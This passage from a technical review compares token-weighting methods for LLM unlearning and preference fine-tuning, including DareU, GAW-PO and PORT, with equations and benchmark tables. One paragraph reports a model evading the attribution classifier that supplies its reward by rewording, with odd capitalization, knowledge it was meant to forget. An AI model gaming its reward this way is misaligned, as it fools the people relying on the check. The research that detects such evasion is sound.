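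RMU's result is more surprising, because Wang, Zhou and colleagues had found it weaker than several preference-based methods on TOFU. Yüce and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. RMU depends heavily on which layer it alters, and they chose the fourth after a search. They started each method from its recommended settings, ran up to 50 automated trials on the small TOFU model, and then tried five learning rates on the large one. Several older methods did much better than their published results, so part of the progress reported for newer methods may come from comparing them with poorly tuned baselines.

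One full pass of judge-based evaluation cost about $180, so settings were tuned using extraction strength on TOFU and ROUGE on RWKU, and the judge scored only the final models. Yüce and colleagues criticise both metrics. A method like FUNDIAL, for which extraction strength is misleading, might have done better if it had been tuned using the judge.

All the final results come from single runs, so small gaps between methods mean little. ATWU's advantage disappears on small forget sets, where the scorer has few examples and few updates to learn from. On TOFU's 1% task with the small model, ATWU's net score was only 29.5, behind SatImp, SimNPO and NPO, and far behind DPO's 72.2. ATWU's model still revealed the answers to 21 of the task's 40 questions and SatImp's to 22, but the DPO model revealed only 7. With the large model, DPO led again (70.6 against 50.0), though its win rate fell to 36.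 A request to delete a few personal details would be closer to the 1% task than to the 10% task.

### The same weights in NPO, SimNPO and DPO

The scorer also works with losses that penalise whole answers. For NPO, the answer's log-probability becomes a weighted sum,

$$\frac{|y|}{\sum_j z_j}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}z_k\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}),$$

while the reference model's log-probability stays unweighted. The fraction in front makes the weights add up to the number of tokens, as in ETW. For DPO, the same change applies only to the rejected answer, because the preferred answer is text that the model should produce. SimNPO's average uses the scores without rescaling them.

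| RWKU, ten people | Forgetting | Retain loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| DPO with ATWU weights | 19.6 | 13.2 | 6.4 |
| NPO | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| NPO with ATWU weights | 53.8 | 34.9 | 18.9 |
| SimNPO | 51.8 | 29.7 | 22.1 |
| SimNPO with ATWU weights | 61.5 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

With all three methods, the models forgot more of the target data and lost less utility. In Wu and Zhou's experiments, selecting a fifth of the tokens also reduced the total penalty, which could have explained their results. Here, rescaling keeps the total weight the same for NPO and DPO, so their improvement more likely comes from how the weight is distributed across tokens. The gain is largest for SimNPO, which lacks this control.

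The choice of loss still mattered more than the weights. Weighted NPO remained far below unselective WGA, which scored 51.9 on the same task. One likely reason is that NPO still uses a single fading factor for the whole answer.

### Rewards for the model's own answers

ATWU and the methods compared with it penalise a fixed text. DareU, which Lu, Pan and colleagues introduced in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (May 2026), instead penalises the model's own answers when they can still be attributed to the forgotten source. It first trains a small classifier on the full dataset to estimate which data owner's texts a response draws on. It then uses the reinforcement learning method PPO to reduce the probability that the classifier assigns to the owner whose data the model should forget. A KL retain term protects the model's other knowledge.

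One example shows the appeal of this target. When asked about a book by an invented author, the original model gave the correct title, and the classifier attributed the reply to the forgotten source with probability 0.9998. The probability was 0.006 for a retrained model, which invented a title, and 0.28 for a collapsed model, which repeated the word "keen". Gradient ascent favours the collapsed reply because it is the least likely of the three, whereas the classifier's scores favour the fluent wrong answer.

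To divide the reward among tokens, DareU runs the classifier on growing portions of the response, one slice at a time. Write $a_j$ for the attribution score of the response up to the end of the slice that contains token $j$. Token $k$ gets the reward

$$r_k=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\chi(a_j)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_k,\qquad \chi(a)=\max\!\Big(-1,\ \frac{\ln(1-a)}{1.05}\Big).$$

The KL term limits how far the model moves from its previous version. The function $\chi$ is close to zero for a low attribution score and falls to its minimum of −1 at a score of about 0.65. PPO then evaluates each token by comparing the discounted sum of rewards from that token on with a learned estimate of the sum's usual value.

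In an answer about Ameen, the attribution score might jump in the slice that contains "Karachi". The words just before it also lose credit because their sums include the later rewards, and the words after it do so through the running average. DareU therefore assigns credit to a stretch of text around "Karachi" more than to the word itself.

Lu and colleagues tested how finely the reward needs to be divided, using Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% task with three random seeds. The first two columns give the word overlap with the true answers. The last column combines the gaps between each model and a retrained one into a score where 1 is a perfect match.

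| Reward | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | Match with retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.381 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| One for the whole response | 0.631 | 0.813 | 0.655 |
| One per slice | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
| One per token | 0.427 | 0.804 | 0.822 |

Within the same training budget, the model forgot much less of the forget set with a single reward for the whole response than with a reward for each slice or token. Damage to the retain set was about the same in all three versions. Rewarding single tokens instead of slices made no clear difference, and slices need fewer calls to the classifier. The ablation supports local credit, but it doesn't test whether the penalty reached the secret words, since even the per-token version spreads credit over their neighbours.

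Lu and colleagues report that DareU matched the retrained model better than every other method they tried, while NPO scored only 0.239. However, they trained their NPO baseline on the forget set alone and searched only four learning rates. Given Yüce and colleagues' results with RMU, such a large gap is weak evidence against NPO. DareU was also slower than NPO on TOFU, taking about 470 seconds compared with 137, though retraining took 1,220. On abstracts of scientific papers, DareU reduced overlap with the forget set only from 0.825 to 0.456, while retraining reduced it to 0.172.

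When a classifier supplies the reward, the model may learn to fool it. About 4% of DareU's replies to forget-set questions were gibberish, compared with 24% for NPO. One DareU reply listed geology books by "Hinah AmeEN" with titles such as "Street KarAChi Karst Geology". The titles are invented and the capitalization is odd, but the model still connected her with Karachi. Lu and colleagues checked for this kind of evasion with other attribution methods. The score from the classifier used in training fell from 0.74 to 0.32, and the score from a separately trained classifier fell from 0.82 to 0.42. The score from a method that detects hidden watermarks in the training texts fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.70.

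## Token weights in preference fine-tuning, 2024 to late 2026

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives every token of a rejected answer the same weight, so it penalizes the whole answer even when only one word is wrong, as in unlearning. But preference data also includes a preferred answer to the same question, and comparing the two can show which words are wrong.

### Two answers that differ in one fact

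Suppose a developer wants a model to say correctly where Hina Ameen studied, and the dataset contains this pair:

- Preferred: "She studied geology at the University of Karachi and later taught there."
- Rejected: "She studied geology at the University of Lahore and later taught there."

The two answers share eleven of their twelve words. The seven words before the name also have the same context in both answers, so DPO raises and lowers their log-probabilities by equal amounts, and the changes cancel exactly. At the name, the softmax terms also cancel, so DPO raises the logit of "Karachi" by one unit, lowers that of "Lahore" by one unit, and does not directly change any other logit.

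Tokens after the name have different contexts in the two responses. DPO makes "and" more likely after "Karachi" and less likely after "Lahore". If the probability of "and" is 0.6 after "Karachi" and 0.5 after "Lahore", its logit rises in proportion to 0.4 in the first context and falls in proportion to 0.5 in the second. The model probably represents the two contexts similarly, so these changes also mostly cancel, but a small net penalty on "and" remains.

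Few real pairs match this closely. The rejected answer might read "Her geology degree is from the University of Lahore, where she later taught." It makes the same single mistake, but its wording differs from the first word, so nothing cancels exactly. DPO lowers the probability of "geology", "University" and "taught" in the rejected answer while raising it in the preferred one, and the net effect depends on how the model represents the two sentences.

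### Log-ratios as token rewards

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO can nevertheless learn which tokens matter. They treat writing as a series of decisions, each of which adds one token and may earn a reward $g_k$. Let $V_k$ be the value of the text before token $k$, roughly the reward that the best model can still expect from there, net of the penalty for leaving the reference model. For the best model $p^*$,

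$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}=g_k+V_{k+1}-V_k.$$

The values cancel when summed over an answer, except for the first, which depends only on the question. For two answers to the same question, the difference between their summed log-ratios gives the difference between their total rewards, which DPO fits. So each token's log-ratio acts as a reward for that token.

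In the example, suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 at its last word and a wrong one receives 0. Set $\beta=1$, and let the reference model give each of the two cities a probability of 0.5 and every other word a probability of 1. The value before the city name is $\log(0.5e^1+0.5e^0)=0.62$. It becomes 1 after "Karachi" and 0 after "Lahore". The log-ratio is 0.38 for "Karachi", −0.62 for "Lahore" and zero for every other word, including the last one, so all the credit or blame goes to the city name.

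Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any token reward in this way, up to shifts that change neither the preferences nor the best model. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds the right token rewards, because the recorded preferences constrain only their sums. A model could get the same DPO loss on this pair by leaving each city's probability at 0.5 and making each of the four words after "Lahore" 22% less likely, but it would still name the wrong city half the time. The theory also describes what a model may have learned by the end of training, but during training DPO still gives all the rejected tokens the same weight.

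The evidence for credit assignment is a handful of examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary of a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. The researchers call this an encouraging sign that needs a larger study.

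Their framework also gives another reason why preferred answers lose probability in DPO. The log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own answers, equals minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained one, so it is negative whenever the two differ. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so the average probability of those answers should fall.

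### TDPO and TIS-DPO

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that under DPO the model drifts from its reference faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, measures the KL divergence at every token and adds a term to the loss that limits the drift on rejected answers. On a set of dialogues, TDPO distinguished preferred from rejected answers with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and its answers were more varied. Despite the name, TDPO gives all tokens equal weight, and later comparisons found little gain over DPO. *TGDPO* (2025) describes TDPO's performance on chat benchmarks as very close to DPO's.

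Token weights came with Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*. They train one copy of the model with DPO and another with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, then compare the probabilities that the two copies, $p^+$ and $p^-$, give to each token. The weight is

$$w_k=\exp\!\big(\pm\,\text{clip}(\log p^+_k-\log p^-_k)\big),$$

with a plus sign for preferred answers and a minus sign for rejected ones. Clipping keeps the difference between −0.5 and 1.5. A word that both copies find equally likely gets a weight of 1, and a rejected word that the swapped copy strongly favours gets 1.65. This applies the token-reward idea directly, since the two copies' log-ratios supply the weights for a third training run.

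Liu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B and trained it with token weights. A safety classifier rated 96.7% of the trained model's answers to harmful prompts as safe, compared with 74.4% for DPO. Setting all the weights to 1 gave 74.9%, so nearly all the gain came from the weights. Random weights gave only 21%, but that control is hard to interpret because the random numbers were drawn from the clipping range. If Liu and colleagues used these numbers directly as weights, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction.

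The results depended heavily on the source of the weights. When the two copies were the same model, one instructed to be harmless and the other harmful, the result was 75.9%, barely better than DPO. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a different reason to expect good weights to help. A model can move only so far from its reference, and movement on unimportant tokens counts toward that limit without increasing the reward.

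### Sparing the correct steps in wrong answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use fixed preference pairs, but the correct answers it samples for a question can help judge the tokens in the wrong ones. Deng and colleagues traced weak learning in GRPO to wrong answers that were nearly right, and their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), uses the correct answers in this way.

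They also show that GRPO penalises wrong answers most when they are rare. When a fraction $p$ of the answers to a question is correct, each wrong answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ and each correct one $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. With seven correct answers out of eight, the wrong one gets a weight of about 2.6, seven times the weight of each correct one. On a question this easy, most of the reasoning in the wrong answer may well be sound.

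NTHR scores each token of a wrong answer against every token of the correct answers:

$$s_{k'}=\sum_{\text{correct answers}}\ \sum_k\alpha_{k,k'}\,h_k\cdot h_{k'}.$$

Here $h_k$ and $h_{k'}$ are the hidden representations at the two positions, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are there. A high score means that penalising the token would also make the correct answers less likely. NTHR reduces or removes the penalty on tokens that score above the threshold, which is the average score of the tokens in the least typical correct answer.

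One question is how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it omits 29 and counts eight instead of nine. The high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are part of the correct method.

In tests of a single update, removing the penalty on these tokens raised the probability of the correct answers more than GRPO did, while removing it from an equal number of random tokens helped only a little. Full training on mathematics problems gave smaller gains. The average over five tests rose from 41.1% to 41.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and from 33.9% to 36.3% for a general 3-billion-parameter model. The general model's gain came almost entirely from two short competition exams, where a single question is worth 2.5 points or more. On two of the three larger tests, it did slightly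 worse than with GRPO.

### GAW-PO: comparing gradients

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, in *GAW-PO* (October 2026), bring the same idea to DPO. They compute the gradient $g_k^-$ of each rejected token's log-probability and compare it with two directions, the gradient of the preferred answer in the same pair and the average gradient of all preferred answers in the dataset. The score and weight are

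$$s_k=\max\big(g_k^-\cdot g^+_{\text{pair}},\ g_k^-\cdot g^+_{\text{all}}\big),\qquad w_k=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_k}{\max_j|s_j|}\right).$$

If the inner product is positive, lowering the rejected token's probability also pushes down the probability of preferred answers, so the token gets a smaller weight. Preferred tokens keep a weight of 1. To build the preferred direction, the method divides each preferred token's gradient by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so that the few tokens the model gives low probability don't dominate.

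A simplified calculation shows what this does to the pair about Ameen. In this calculation, only the model's output vectors change, and each word is compared only with the preferred word at the same position.

| Rejected word | Situation | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore | probability 0.4, with "Karachi" at 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.73 |
| University | shared, probability 0.7, one alternative | 0.30 | 0.35 |
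| of | shared, probability 0.99, one alternative | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The wrong city gets the largest weight, and the uncertain shared word gets the smallest. The weight of "of" stays near 0.5 because its gradient is tiny, but the tiny gradient also means that DPO barely changes the word's probability.

The scaling also limits how selective the method can be. Scores lie between −1 and 1 after division, so all weights fall between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token is therefore penalized, and none gets more than 2.7 times the weight of another. Because the weights average about half, the updates to the words that both answers share at the start no longer cancel. The preferred answer raises the probability of these words at full strength and the rejected one lowers it at about half strength, so their probability rises overall, much as it would in ordinary training on good text.

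Computing a large model's full gradient separately for every token would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters that capture the main directions of each weight matrix. Scoring the dataset once took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a full training run. The token weights then stay fixed during training.

The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, trained on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, with three seeds. AAO, one of the baselines, gives less weight to tokens that closely match a token in the other answer in the pair.

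| Method | Average of 11 | BBH (reasoning) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.9 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 31.5 |
| DPO | 41.0 | 45.5 | 21.4 | 33.3 |
| SimPO | 40.6 | 45.5 | 21.1 | 32.1 |
| AAO | 40.5 | 44.9 | 20.9 | 30.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.3 | 45.3 | 21.9 | 34.1 |
| GAW-PO | 42.0 | 49.8 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

GAW-PO leads DPO by about one point, and BBH and LiveCodeBench account for nearly three quarters of that lead. The comparison is flawed because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times DPO's. In a separate experiment with equal learning rates, the two methods behaved similarly at this setting of $\beta$, so the learning rate may explain much of the lead.

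The second experiment lowered $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference. DPO did best at $\beta=0.02$ and lost almost all its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average, 47.8, at 0.002. Two controls at $\beta=0.002$ show where this stability comes from. One gives every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and the other draws the weights at random between 0 and 1.

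| Weights on rejected tokens, $\beta=0.002$ | Average of 11 | MATH | BBH | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Uniform | 45.7 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.4 |
| Random | 44.5 | 76.6 | 64.0 | 53.9 |

Halving the penalty on every token gives about three quarters of the improvement over the starting model. Choosing the tokens adds another two points, more than half of which come from HumanEval+, but makes no difference on MATH. Selection probably helps most on HumanEval+ because a wrong program usually shares most of its code with a correct one.

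The printed examples show that the weights depend on context. In an answer that classifies chemical oxides, the token "acid" gets a low weight where the classification is right and a high weight where it is wrong. When an error spans several tokens, the first tends to get the highest weight.

### PORT: weights for unreliable labels

GAW-PO assumes that the preferred answer is better, but people sometimes mislabel preferences, and a swapped pair would make it protect the wrong words. In *PORT* (November 2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues derive weights meant to limit the harm from such errors.

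PORT pairs the preferred and rejected answers position by position, padding the shorter one, and gives each position $k$ a single weight for both tokens. Write $\delta_k$ for the preferred token's log-ratio minus the rejected token's, and $\eta$ for the chance that the label is wrong. Wrong labels bias the training gradient. Down-weighting the risky positions reduces that bias but also distorts what the model learns from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues bound both effects and minimise

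$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_k\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_k\rVert\big]+\frac1\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p_w\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the data, $p_w$ is the same distribution after weighting, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The average weight must be 1. The solution is $w_k\propto e^{-\lambda\eta\lVert\nabla\delta_k\rVert}$, so a position gets less weight if its label is doubtful and its gradient large.

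Neither quantity is available cheaply. PORT therefore ranks all the tokens in a training batch by probability and uses the ranks instead. If $F$ is the share of tokens in the batch that are less likely than the given one, the weight is

$$w_k=\gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F_{\text{rejected},k}-F_{\text{preferred},k})},\qquad \gamma=1.5,\ \rho=0.3.$$

PORT lowers the weight when the rejected token is more likely under the model than the preferred one, since this suggests the label may be wrong. Suppose "Karachi" ranks at 0.7 and "Lahore" at 0.4. The position gets a weight of 1.64 with the correct label and 1.37 with the labels swapped. The rank gap takes almost no compute to calculate, but it only loosely approximates the theoretical quantity it replaces. Across 8,752 tokens, the two had a correlation of 0.45, so the rank gap explains about a fifth of the variation.

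A model's disagreement with a label is also an ambiguous hint, because the model may simply be wrong. DPO gives such pairs more weight, since the model can learn the most from them, while PORT gives them less. Position matching also causes problems when the answers are worded differently. For the rejected answer that begins "Her geology degree", PORT would compare "Karachi" with "of".

Zhu and colleagues started their main experiments from Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. They flipped 30% of the preference labels and compared PORT with methods that weight or filter whole pairs, including $\beta$-DPO, which adapts $\beta$ to the data, and SamS, which selects the pairs to train on in each batch. The reward column gives scores from a separate model of human preferences, and the win rates come from GPT-4 comparing each model's answers with the starting model's. The safety column comes from separate training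 on a dialogue dataset.

| Method | Reward, Llama | Win rate, Llama | Reward, Qwen | Win rate, Qwen | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8% | 2.18 | 46.3% | 42% |
| $\beta$-DPO | 3.42 | 63.2% | 2.73 | 50.2% | 51% |
| SamS | 3.68 | 64.8% | 2.84 | 53.8% | 53% |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6% | 2.98 | 53.6% | 55% |

PORT clearly beats DPO, but its lead over SamS is small, at 55% against 53% on a safety test of 100 prompts, or two answers. PORT's safety declined less than that of DPO or $\beta$-DPO as label noise increased. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, PORT's share of safe answers fell from 56% to 53%, while DPO's fell from 45% to 38% and $\beta$-DPO's from 54% to 47%.

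The safety score also counts irrelevant answers as safe. When asked how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in, the PORT model replied with a long account of someone's Mother's Day, which the paper prints as an example of a harmless answer.

It remains unclear how much of PORT's gain comes from weighting tokens differently. With the chosen settings, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT strengthens every position, some more than others. A uniform weight of 1.5 would be the same as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15, and Zhu and colleagues don't report that control. In their hyperparameter search, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the margin between correct and incorrect answers on held-out data, whereas changing $\rho$, which controls the differences between positions, had a much smaller effect. Their baselines also include no other token-weighting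 method.

### Unlearning without a preferred answer

In the pair about Ameen, the preferred answer shows that "Lahore" is the error without any labels. NPO works from only the true sentence about Karachi, and nothing in that sentence marks the city as more sensitive than the words around it. Unlearning methods therefore use outside labels, assistant models, entropy or a learned scorer.

Adding a preferred answer doesn't always help identify which words to unlearn. When Zhang and colleagues paired each forget answer with "I don't know", the two shared almost no words, so comparing them couldn't distinguish "Karachi" from "of". A better preferred answer would be the same sentence with another city, because DPO would then leave alone the words before the city's name. But writing that sentence requires knowing which word to replace, so someone still has to label the words. Eldan and Russinovich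 had GPT-4 do this for Harry Potter by listing the distinctive terms. DiPO doesn't require a written preferred answer, but it treats "of" and "Karachi" alike.

An unlearning method could still borrow part of GAW-PO by comparing each forget token's gradient with the average gradient of the retain set. This should help protect words that also matter in the retained texts, but the average would be a weaker guide than a matched pair. In GAW-PO, the preferred answer to the same question determined the score of 79% of the rejected tokens, and the dataset-wide average determined the score of the other 21%.
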